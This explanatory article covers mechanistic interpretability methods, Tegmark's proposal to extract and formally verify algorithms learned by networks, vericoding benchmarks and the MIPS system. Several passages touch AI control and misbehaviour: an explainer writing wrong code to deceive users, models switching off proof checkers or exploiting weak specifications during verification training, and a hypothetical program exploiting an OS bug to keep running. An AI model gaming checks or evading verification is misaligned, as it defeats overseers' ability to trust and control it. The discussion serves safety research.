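# Using one AI system to extract the algorithm another has learned

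## What a learned algorithm is and how an explanation of it is tested

Algorithm extraction is the attempt to work out the procedure a trained neural network uses to turn inputs into outputs, and to state that procedure outside the network, for example as a few lines of code. This procedure is the network's learned algorithm, which no person wrote. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. In the 1990s, researchers were already turning small networks into finite-state automata, simple machines that step through a fixed list of states. But today's networks are too large to inspect by hand, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes, so researchers have begun to automate parts of the work, often with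 another AI model. The target network is the network that needs explaining, and the explainer is the automated system that produces the explanation.

A network may learn an algorithm that a person would not choose. For example, one small network was trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. It learned to use a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves of different frequencies. Sharkey and colleagues mention that researchers understood this only in retrospect.

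Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study such mechanisms by examining and altering a network's internals rather than only observing its inputs and outputs. Sharkey and colleagues describe the usual work as taking the network apart, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess.

### A network small enough to read

A neural network is a chain of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Without a nonlinear function, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

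Training sets a network's weights and biases. A training program compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input, vary from one input to the next.

Suppose training has produced this network:

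```
neuron 1 = ReLU( 1·x + 0)
neuron 2 = ReLU(-1·x + 0)
output   = 1·(neuron 1) + 1·(neuron 2) + 0
```

For x = −3, neuron 1 receives −3 and outputs 0, neuron 2 receives 3 and outputs 3, and the network's output is 3. For x = 5, the activations are 5 and 0, and the output is 5. The network computes the absolute value. A reader can work this out from its four weights (1, −1, 1 and 1) in about a minute, but nobody can do the same with billions of weights.

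### The parts of a transformer

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. This running list is the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice, as Barez and colleagues set out (they leave aside some rescaling steps):

```
h'  = h  + Attention(h)
h'' = h' + MLP(h')
```

So at any depth the stream equals the token's starting values plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers can therefore ask what one part contributed to the total.

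The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information between tokens. It computes a "query" from one token and "keys" from the others, and the better a key matches the query, the more information the head copies over from that key's token. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each token separately. It takes weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function, and takes weighted sums again. The absolute-value network above is an MLP layer with two neurons.

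A component is any part that researchers can study separately, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole MLP layer. The architecture defines these parts, but they may not be the best way to divide the network. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things.

### A sentence, a circuit or a program

A sentence could explain the two-neuron network: "One neuron passes positive numbers through, the other flips negative numbers to positive, and the network adds the results." Anyone can read this, but it is also easy to write a sentence that is true and describes no mechanism, such as "the network drops the sign".

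An explanation could be a circuit, which is the subset of components and connections that produces one behaviour. The circuit for the absolute value is the whole network. The circuit for the narrower behaviour "turn −3 into 3 and −7 into 7" is the path from the input through neuron 2 to the output, which leaves out neuron 1. A circuit shows where a computation happens, but it needs labels to show what each part does.

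Or it could be a program:

```
def f(x):
    positive_part = max(x, 0)
    negative_part = max(-x, 0)
    return positive_part + negative_part
```

An explanation written as a program can be run, so a computer can compare its outputs with the target network's on any number of inputs, and no human has to judge the wording. Some researchers write such programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer.

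In practice, explanations combine these forms. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They describe the procedure in words as three steps: find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They also describe a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred before, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group, the Name Mover Heads, copies the remaining name to the output.

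### Changing the inside of the network

If neuron 2 handles the negative numbers, removing it should make the network fail only on negative numbers. Testing this requires a causal intervention, in which a researcher changes or removes an internal activation and observes the effect on the output. The simplest kind is ablation, which overwrites a component's activation with a fixed value, often zero.

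| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output | Output with neuron 2 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

This result matches the explanation's prediction, but it depends on using zero as the replacement value. Wang and colleagues call zero arbitrary, because later parts of a network may rely on a component's average activation as a constant. They use mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. If the inputs to the two-neuron network are spread evenly between −10 and 10, neuron 2's average activation is 2.5. With that replacement, the output for −3 is 2.5, close to the right answer, and the output for 5 is 7.5. Mean ablation therefore causes a larger error at 5 than at −3, whereas zero ablation caused an error only at −3. Both results are correct, so a report that neuron 2 "matters" or "does not matter"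 means little unless it names the replacement value. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution among the choices that researchers often leave implicit.

Activation patching is more targeted. It overwrites an activation with the one that the same component had on a different input. (*Causal Abstraction* (2023) observes that some authors count ablation as patching too.) In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a researcher runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one component's activation with the saved one, and measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". This is repeated for every component of interest. Both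 prompts are in English and about a landmark's location, so any change in the answer has to do with which landmark is named.

Patching can also distinguish between explanations that predict the same output on every ordinary input. Suppose a rival explanation of the two-neuron network describes both neurons in the same way, but has the network output the larger of the two activations instead of their sum. On every input at least one activation is zero, so the larger activation and the sum are equal. But if we save neuron 1's activation from a run on 5 and insert it into a run on −3, the neurons hold 5 and 3. The rival explanation then predicts an output of 5, and the original predicts 8. The network outputs 8, which rules out the rival explanation.

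The drawback is that no real input puts the network in that state, which can make the results misleading in a large network. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* cites a result by Makelov and colleagues, who showed that a patch can change behaviour by activating a dormant pathway rather than the one the network normally uses.

The direction of the patch also matters. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not show it tests what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests what is necessary to keep it. If either of two components can do a job alone, restoring one is enough, but breaking only one changes nothing. A small effect from an ablation therefore does not show that a component was not involved. When Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Mover Heads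 from GPT-2 small at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

### The same outputs by different steps

The least that an explanation should do is match the target network's outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, ask for agreement with high probability on inputs from a stated distribution, since agreement on every possible input is too much to demand in practice. The program above meets this standard. So does another one:

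```
def g(x):
    return sqrt(x * x)
```

This program matches the network's outputs but not its internal steps. For −3 it computes 9 and then 3, while the network's activations are 0 and 3. Also, g does not have a separate branch for each sign, so a reader could not tell from it that setting one neuron to zero would make the network wrong on negative numbers but leave it correct on positive ones.

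The difference between g and the network can matter even when their answers agree. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the largest finite number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the input is 10²⁰, the square that g computes overflows to infinity, while the network correctly returns 10²⁰. Testing g on a million ordinary numbers would not have revealed this. The danger in AI systems is similar but less clear-cut. Barez and colleagues warn that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one relying on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts.

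Networks can differ in this way too. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018) builds the absolute value as 2·ReLU(x) − x. Setting its ReLU to zero changes the output for 5 to −5, whereas setting neuron 1 of the earlier network to zero changes it to 0. Unmodified, the two networks give the same output for every input, so an explainer cannot tell them apart by comparing outputs.

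Faithfulness, which g lacks, is the degree to which an explanation describes what the network does internally, beyond predicting its outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They advise against using human judgement to measure faithfulness, because people who could judge it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also expect perfect faithfulness to be out of reach, because explanations lose information by simplifying, so they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring that degree as an open problem, since different tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

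For programs, at least, Palumbo and colleagues have turned the idea into something countable. They cut the network and the program into the same number of steps and define a translation from activations into the program's variables, and another one back. Then they ask:

- Does each step of the program, given the network's own translated activations, produce what the network produces next?
- Does the program, run from the start, still agree with the network after every step?
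- Does the network's final output survive when program steps, singly or in a run from the start, replace the network's own?

Counting the disagreements on a test set gives an error rate for each question. Checking each step separately is not enough, because errors add up. If ten steps are each right 95% of the time, the full program could, in the worst case, be right only half the time.

Palumbo and colleagues applied these checks to a small transformer they had trained to decide whether any assignment of five true-or-false variables satisfies all ten clauses of a logical formula. The early layers turn the formula into a list of clauses, and the later layers try out the possible assignments. Brute force is feasible because five variables have only 32 assignments. The researchers could not read the later layers' method off the attention patterns, so they used automatically learned decision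 trees to describe it.

However, the checks are less strict if the translation can do computation that the network doesn't. For the two-neuron network, a translation that squares both activations and adds them turns 0 and 3 into 9, so g passes even though the network never does the squaring. This is one way different explanations can pass the same tests.

### Accounting for all of the behaviour

An explanation can be right about every step it mentions and still leave much out. For example, someone who tests the two-neuron network only on positive numbers might conclude that it uses neuron 1 to return its input unchanged. This explanation matches the network's outputs and internal steps on every test, but it omits neuron 2, which is half of the network.

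Wang and colleagues faced a subtler version of this problem with their 26 heads. They measured performance as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 for GPT-2 small. When they mean-ablated the attention heads outside the circuit and left the MLP layers in place, the circuit reached 87% of that average. They call this faithfulness, as does much of the literature on circuits, but recovering a model's performance is a weaker standard than describing its reasoning, which is what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by the term. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

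A circuit can score highly and still be incomplete. If a network contains two redundant circuits, either one alone recovers the full performance, so a researcher who finds one has no reason to look for the other. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, in which the circuit and the full model should still perform alike after any set of heads is removed from both. They also tested minimality, meaning whether every head in the circuit is needed, and found that each head made a difference of at least 1% of the original score in some setting.

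Completeness was harder to test because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so the researchers sampled. When they removed heads at random, or a whole class of heads at once, the circuit's score stayed close to the model's. Then they ran a search that picked heads one by one to widen the gap between the scores, and it found sets that produced gaps as large as 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original score. Those sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the sets had in common.

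## Max Tegmark's proposal for an AI neuroscientist

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, has proposed having an AI system do the kind of work that human researchers did to find the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. He calls such a system an AI neuroscientist. He wants to replace the network with ordinary code that runs the algorithm it learned, because people can prove things about the code. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) presents this as a way to keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

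### From a specification to a checked proof

The plan relies on formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. A test shows only that the program worked on the inputs somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every input that the specification allows. In outline, the plan runs as follows:

1. A person writes a specification, a precise statement of what the finished program must do.
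2. A neural network learns the task.
3. A second AI system, the explainer, studies the trained network and writes what it has learned as readable code.
4. An AI system searches for a proof that the code meets the specification.
5. A small, simple program checks the proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro do not try to prove anything about the network itself, because they think the inner workings of language models are far too messy. They expect ordinary code to replace the network without any loss of performance, because they think networks are better only at learning. Training can improve a network through small adjustments, while a search for the best Python program has to go through separate candidates, whose number grows exponentially with the program's length. After training, a network is just one way to run a computation on parallel hardware, and they think ordinary code could do the same computation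 as fast or faster.

Tegmark's usual example is binary addition, which he used in his TED talk, *How to keep AI under control* (2023), and in a shorter talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2023). He and Ziming Liu trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, to add binary numbers. An automated system, later published as MIPS, analysed the network and wrote Python code that does the same job. Tegmark and Liu then put the code into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

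A finite proof can cover infinitely many numbers because it follows the structure of the program. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, include a specification for almost the same task. Simplified, and with the ones digit written first, it is:

```
value(empty list)          = 0
value(digit d, then rest)  = d + 2·value(rest)

required: value(add(p, q)) = value(p) + value(q)
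```

The requirement does not mention carrying, which is the program's business. At each position the program takes a digit a from p, a digit b from q and a carry c. It writes a digit s and passes on a new carry c′. There are only eight combinations of a, b and c, and in each of them a + b + c = s + 2c′. Suppose the program handles the remaining digits correctly, including the carry c′. Then the value of its whole output is

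```
s + 2·(value(rest of p) + value(rest of q) + c′)
  = (a + b + c) + 2·value(rest of p) + 2·value(rest of q)
  = value(p) + value(q) + c
```

which is the right answer. So if the program is correct for numbers of n digits, it is also correct for n + 1. With no digits left it writes the carry, which is correct too, and the first carry is 0. That settles the matter for numbers of any length.

### Why nobody has to trust the explainer

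A proof is a string of symbols. Even with only two symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100, or about 10³⁰, so nobody can find a proof by trying them all. Checking a proof is much easier, because a checker only has to confirm that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker for the formal mathematical language Metamath that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

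AI would help with the search for a proof. If a system can guess a useful halfway point, it can look for two proofs of length 50 instead of one of length 100, which cuts the number of candidates from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2⁵⁰ + 2⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to be good at choosing such intermediate goals.

If the explainer writes code that adds some numbers wrongly, whether by mistake or to deceive its users, no valid proof exists for that code, so the checker will reject any proof that comes with it. People can therefore use code that passes the check without trusting the explainer or understanding the code or the proof. They still have to trust the specification, the checker and the machine that runs the program. For this reason, Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write the code and the proof, but never the checker.

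The 300-line figure is for Metamath, though, and the addition example used Dafny. Dafny uses an automated solver for much of the proof work. The solver is a far larger program, and anyone who relies on the result has to trust it as well.

The plan also doesn't require the extracted program to be faithful to the network's internal steps. The program g from earlier, which computes √(x²), would pass a specification for the absolute value in exact arithmetic. Its steps differ from those of the two-neuron network, but this doesn't matter in Tegmark's plan because nobody will run the network.

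### From extraction to self-export

Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to get the code. An AI could write down what it knows, or a second AI could extract it from the first one's weights. They worried that self-explanation may take an AI at the level of AGI, since humans are the only species that can do it fairly well, and that by then it could be too late. In Kekenet's transcript of the TED talk, a different AI does the extracting, like a neuroscientist. In the FAR.AI talk of the same month, Tegmark offered this approach as the fallback for when an AI isn't powerful enough to write the desired tool directly.

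In his second FAR.AI talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2025), Tegmark's proposal no longer included the AI neuroscientist. FAR.AI's page for the talk is dated 30 November 2025, but its *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) lists the talk on 1 December, the first day of the workshop. Tegmark now proposed that people stop planning to deploy their most powerful networks, use them only for learning, and have them export their knowledge and algorithms to formally verified software. He calls writing such software vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes code from a plain-English request and nobody proves the code correct. Tegmark said that if Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, invented a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, nobody would put him in the rocket to steer. They would ask him to write the algorithm down and then verify it.

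He also conjectured that the fraction of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with the network's intelligence. Cats can't code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into Python, so a superintelligent system should manage more. In the abstract of his 1 September talk, *Neural network interpretability* (2026), he describes the "ultimate interpretability challenge" as enabling AI systems to "self-export" what they have learned into verified code.

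So the target network and the explainer have become the same system. The conjecture also rests on the observation, which worried Tegmark and Omohundro in 2023, that exporting one's own knowledge takes a lot of intelligence. If that is true, the method will work best on the systems that are most dangerous to build. Tegmark's only evidence for the conjecture in the talk was the comparison between cats and people.

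### How well vericoding works

In a vericoding task, a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. Success rates are some evidence of how well models find proofs (step 4 above), but not of how well they extract algorithms, because the task doesn't involve examining a trained network.

Bursuc and colleagues, who include Tegmark, collected 12,504 specifications from older verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software. The tasks are in three languages: Dafny, Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and Lean (a language and proof assistant popular with mathematicians). They tested nine off-the-shelf language models on the tasks that passed quality checks. Each model usually had five attempts at a task and was given the error messages after each failure. A script rejected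 solutions that used known tricks, such as inserting a command that switches the proof checker off.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Tegmark quoted the right-hand column in his 2025 talk. That column combines the results of nine models, which together can do a good deal more than any one of them. He also said that automatic verification, where the code already exists and only the proof is missing, had improved from 68% to 96% in a year. The 68% was one model's score, but the 96% again combines several models' results. The best single model in the newer test reached 89%, which is still a large improvement.

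These models are more than a year old. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, June 2026) reported 92.7% on the same 782 verification tasks with a single system that uses the verifier's error messages to repair its proofs. Results on writing code and proof together depend heavily on the tasks. On *AlgoVeri*, a benchmark of 77 classical algorithms with identical requirements in all three languages, Gemini-3 Flash scores 40.3% in Dafny, the easiest of the three.

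Most tasks in the 2025 benchmark need fewer than 100 lines of code. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead tested agents on 43 whole software projects, written in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. A project counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification. The best agent solved 27 projects, and ten were not solved by any agent tested. The agents sometimes avoided a difficult algorithm by writing a simpler one that met the same specifications. This is valid vericoding, but it would be useless for finding out which algorithm somebody else had used.

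### Objections to the plan

Johannes Mayer published *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification* (2023), a critique of the TED talk, on the day TED released the audio. He mainly asks how anyone would write the specification. This is feasible for a chess player or a theorem prover, because logic can describe the program's whole environment. But nobody knows how to write formally that a program must not kill humans, or even how to refer to a human. Mayer also asks how one can prove an addition program correct without already having one. He answers that one only needs to know which properties the program should have, and he expects that stating them usually takes less space than the program. The addition example supports this, but only because the specification can use the plus sign, which mathematics already defines.

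In reply, Tegmark and Omohundro propose starting with goals that they consider easy to specify and valuable in themselves, such as preventing anyone from getting into a computer without valid credentials. People would remain responsible for the specifications, and AI would help them find gaps.

Even modest specifications can be wrong, however. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. In a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Max Tan trained models by rewarding them for code that passed Dafny's verifier. The reward rose from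 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After he removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their answers, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. A more capable AI would presumably be better at finding such gaps, so this seems to me the most serious problem for the plan.

Some of what a network learns may not reduce to a short program. People can recognise a cat but can't write down how they do it, and code that could recognise one might be as long and opaque as the network. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *provably safe ai* (2023), can imagine a translation into traditional software but doubts that proofs will be tractable for anything more powerful than GPT-4, though he thinks people should try anyway. Tegmark's answer in his 2023 FAR.AI talk was that the vast majority of a large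 language model's parameters store facts, so researchers could move the facts into a database and prove things about the small part that holds the algorithms. This works better for capital cities than for cats, because what a network learns about a cat's appearance doesn't divide neatly into facts and procedure. Tegmark and Omohundro also call for proofs that the probability of a bad outcome is below some limit. For an image classifier, such a proof would need a formal description of the pictures it will receive, which brings back the problem of specification.

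A proof can also be valid but rest on wrong assumptions about the computer that runs the program. Mayer imagines a program with a proof that it will halt within a day, but on a real computer it exploits a bug in the operating system to rewrite itself and keeps running. The program g has a milder form of this problem, since a proof that it is correct in exact arithmetic would not rule out overflow in 32-bit arithmetic. Verus requires programmers to deal with such overflows, which Bursuc and colleagues give as one probable reason for its lower success rate. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the proofs to the operating system and the hardware, so that chips would run only code with a valid proof. They acknowledge that a physical device only approximates a computation, and they list bounding the resulting errors as an unsolved problem.

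Bayesian Investor sees a conflict between that rule and the rest of the plan. Training a network means running it before anyone has proved anything about it, so using networks "only for learning" does not avoid the problem. A defender of the plan would need a separate guarantee about the training process.

Mayer's last worry is that readable versions of advanced algorithms would help people build more powerful AI. He supports the research on condition that researchers keep it secret once it really starts to work. His worry is stronger if extracted code runs faster than the original network, as Tegmark and Omohundro think it may. They suggest that controlling AI chips and the factories that make them could limit the pace of development, but this depends on the worldwide hardware standard they propose.

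### Whether extraction is possible, and whether it is the only way

Tegmark presents the addition example as evidence that the plan is "not impossible", and it does show this for one small network and one task with a perfect specification. Mayer's impression in 2023 was that researchers could extract only very simple algorithms and that interpretability lagged far behind what models could do. At the 2025 workshop where Tegmark spoke, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said his interpretability team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more pragmatic work. Neither account shows that extraction from large networks is impossible. Whether it can be done has to be tested, and a more capable explainer might succeed.

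Tegmark and Omohundro make a much stronger claim in their paper's subtitle, that provably safe systems are "the only path to controllable AGI". They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from them. Computers have a finite number of states. They therefore reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find it.

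For a finite system this is right in principle, because checking every possible state would itself be a proof. But the check could take longer than the age of the universe. A system can therefore be safe even if nobody can find the proof, and a failed search does not mean the system is flawed. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could be safe without explicit proofs. They object that people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate.

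That supports the narrower claim that only a proof can give a guarantee, and that the guarantee holds only relative to a specification and a model of the hardware. Whether control requires a guarantee is a separate question. In his 2023 FAR.AI talk, Tegmark asked for "quantitative safety bounds at least" and compared them to the side-effect rates that drug companies must report, which come from trials, not proofs.

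Even if control did require proofs, it might not require extracting algorithms from networks, because a language model could write the verified code from scratch, as models do in the vericoding benchmarks. The safety plan could therefore work even if extraction failed. Extraction could also succeed on networks for which nobody can write an adequate specification.

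## MIPS: recurrent networks converted to Python

The system that extracted Tegmark's binary adder works on recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network updates a list of numbers called the hidden state after reading each input, much as a finite-state machine moves from one state to another. For example, a machine that checks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switches whenever it reads a one. If a network has learned this task, its hidden states should fall into two groups corresponding to these two states.

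### Earlier work on extracting state machines

In the early 1990s, Giles and colleagues used this resemblance to extract machines from trained networks. They ran a network on many strings, recorded its hidden states, grouped nearby ones into clusters, and treated each cluster as one state of a machine. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) reports that this worked well for networks trained on small artificial languages. In 1996, Casey proved that if a network robustly learns such a language, its hidden states must be organised to match the machine.

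The difficulty was deciding in advance how finely to divide the hidden states. One method cut the range of each hidden number into equal intervals. With 50 hidden numbers and two intervals for each, that makes 2⁵⁰ boxes. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried this method in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017). On networks that had learned ten-state languages, it often produced machines with more than 60,000 states.

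Their own method starts with a single box and splits it only when necessary. It uses L*, an algorithm from the 1980s that learns a state machine from a teacher's answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a given string is in the language. The second is whether a proposed machine is right and, if not, which string it gets wrong. Running the trained network on a string answers the first. For the second, the method compares L*'s proposed machine with a rough machine built from the current boxes. When the two disagree about a string, the method checks the network's output for that string. If the proposed machine is wrong, L* gets the string as a counterexample. Otherwise, the boxes are too coarse, and the method splits one of them.

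The method recovered the correct machine for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. It also exposed mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses had 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The method soon found that this network accepted "25.net", while random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. But the method could not extract a useful machine from that network. The last one it produced had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings.

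Even a correct machine can be hard to read, because it is only a list of states and the moves between them. A machine that keeps a running total of ten numbers between 0 and 99 needs 991 states, while a program needs only one variable and addition. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a system meant to convert such a list into a program. Tegmark is one of its creators.

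### Training the smallest network that works

MIPS uses recurrent networks of this form:

```
h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i)
y_i = g(h_i)
```

At step i, the function f combines the previous hidden state with the input x_i to make the new hidden state h_i. The function g then computes the output y_i from h_i alone. Both functions are small MLPs, and the hidden state starts at zero.

MIPS trains the target network itself and looks for the smallest one that can do the task, since a small network should be easier to read. Five numbers determine the network's shape: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of f and of g. MIPS ranks the roughly 75 million possible shapes by simplicity. For each shape it tries, it trains five networks from different random starting weights. It moves from simpler to more complex shapes in increasingly large jumps until one network gets every answer right on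 a test batch of 65,536 samples, then searches back for the simplest shape that still succeeds.

The resulting networks are small. One hidden number was enough for 16 of the 62 tasks, and no task needed more than 81. The network for binary addition has two hidden numbers and four ReLU neurons. For the task of returning the input from k steps earlier, the smallest network had k + 1 hidden numbers, one for each input it had to store.

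### Simplifying the weights

Even in a network this small, the weights usually look random, because a network can implement the same algorithm in many ways. For example, a network that stores a running total and outputs it gives the same results as one that stores twice the total and halves it at the end. A network with several hidden numbers has many more options, because it can store mixtures, such as the sum and difference of two values instead of the values themselves. Training starts from random weights, so it tends to end with an arbitrary mixture.

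MIPS uses the same freedom to undo the mixing. If f is linear apart from a constant, it has the form f(h, x) = Wh + Vx + b. Let U be the first matrix that g applies to the hidden state. For any invertible matrix A, the network can store Ah instead of h, provided its weights change to match:

```
W' = A W A⁻¹     V' = A V     b' = A b     U' = U A⁻¹
```

The outputs stay the same because A⁻¹ in U' cancels A. MIPS therefore looks for a version of the network with simpler weights, using five steps that Michaud and colleagues call normalizers:

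1. Whitening rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, which makes the next step numerically stable.
2. The Jordan normal form brings W as close as possible to a diagonal matrix, so that the hidden numbers affect one another as little as possible.
3. The Toeplitz step uses the remaining freedom to simplify V, the weights on the input.
4. De-biasing removes any part of the constant b that f would not carry forward, and adjusts g to compensate.
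5. Quantization rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer to that integer.

The effect is easiest to see in a program for adding up the last five numbers. Without the normalizers, MIPS extracted these updates:

```
next_a = -b + c + 190
next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480
next_c = b - e + 8
next_d = -b + e - x + 472
next_e = a + b - e - 187
output = -next_d + 483
```

With the normalizers, it extracted these:

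```
next_a = x
next_b = a
next_c = b
next_d = c
next_e = d
output = next_a + next_b + next_c + next_d + next_e
```

Both versions are correct given suitable starting values. In the second, a reader can see five memory slots, with each number moving along one slot per step until it drops out.

### Finding the integers behind the activations

MIPS has to convert a network's hidden states, which can take any real values, into discrete values that a program can use. It relies on its tasks involving only integers and bits, because a network trained on such tasks often visits only a discrete set of hidden states. When the network does integer arithmetic, these states tend to lie on a lattice, a regular grid that may be stretched, slanted and shifted. MIPS has to work out which integers each lattice point represents.

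Suppose there is one hidden number, and that it takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbouring values are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5. The largest number that divides all of them is 1.5, so this is the spacing of the lattice. With an offset of 0.2, the values become integers:

```
1.7 = 1.5·1 + 0.2
3.2 = 1.5·2 + 0.2
6.2 = 1.5·4 + 0.2
7.7 = 1.5·5 + 0.2
```

The integer 3 would correspond to 4.7, which does not appear in the data, but the method doesn't need every point. The labelling is also not unique. An offset of 1.7 with the integers 0, 1, 3 and 4 would fit equally well, as would labels that count downwards. This probably explains some of the odd constants in the extracted programs. For example, when the task was to return the current number unchanged, MIPS produced a program that stores 99 − x and outputs 99 minus the stored value.

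With two hidden numbers, the method compares the areas of parallelograms spanned by the observed points, because each area is a whole multiple of the area of one lattice cell. With more hidden numbers, it compares volumes. Real activations are noisy, so the method treats remainders below a threshold as zero. It tries many thresholds and keeps the lattice that gives the shortest description of the data. If f is linear, MIPS can skip this search and calculate the lattice's directions from the weights.

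Once every hidden state has integer labels, f and g become lookup tables, and MIPS looks for formulas that reproduce them. If a table is linear, MIPS finds the coefficients by ordinary regression and rounds them to integers. Otherwise it uses symbolic regression, which searches for the formula itself rather than just its coefficients. It tries every formula of up to six symbols, built from variables, constants and ten operations, such as absolute value, multiplication and remainder. If no formula fits, MIPS uses the formula "a", which lets the program run but gives wrong answers, so a finished program doesn't show that the extraction worked.

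### Adding 3 and 3

In the network for binary addition, the hidden states represent two bits, the output digit and the carry. Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 hidden states and found four tight clusters at the corners of a parallelogram, one for each combination of the two bits. A person writing an adder would need to store only the carry, but this network must also store the digit because g computes the output from the hidden state alone.

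MIPS does not know in advance which cluster stands for which pair of bits. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign the labels, so it tries them all and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. To turn a table of bits into a formula, it can always list the input combinations that give 1. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it also tries a formula that uses only their sum. Here is the program that Michaud and colleagues extracted, with descriptive names in place of MIPS's single letters and a few lines merged:

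```
def add(left, right):
    digit, carry = 0, 0
    answer = []
    for i in range(10):
        p, q = left[i], right[i]
        digit, carry = p ^ q ^ carry, p + q + carry > 1
        answer.append(digit)
    return answer
```

The lists left and right hold the two numbers, with the ones digit first. The symbol ^ means exclusive or, so the new output digit is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. In binary, 3 is 11, and adding 3 and 3 goes like this:

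| Step | Carry in | Digits | Total | Output digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining six steps also output 0. The digits 0, 1, 1 represent 0·1 + 1·2 + 1·4 = 6, the correct sum. The four steps in the table cover all four combinations of output digit and carry, one for each cluster. This procedure is the ripple-carry adder, the binary version of the column addition that children learn at school.

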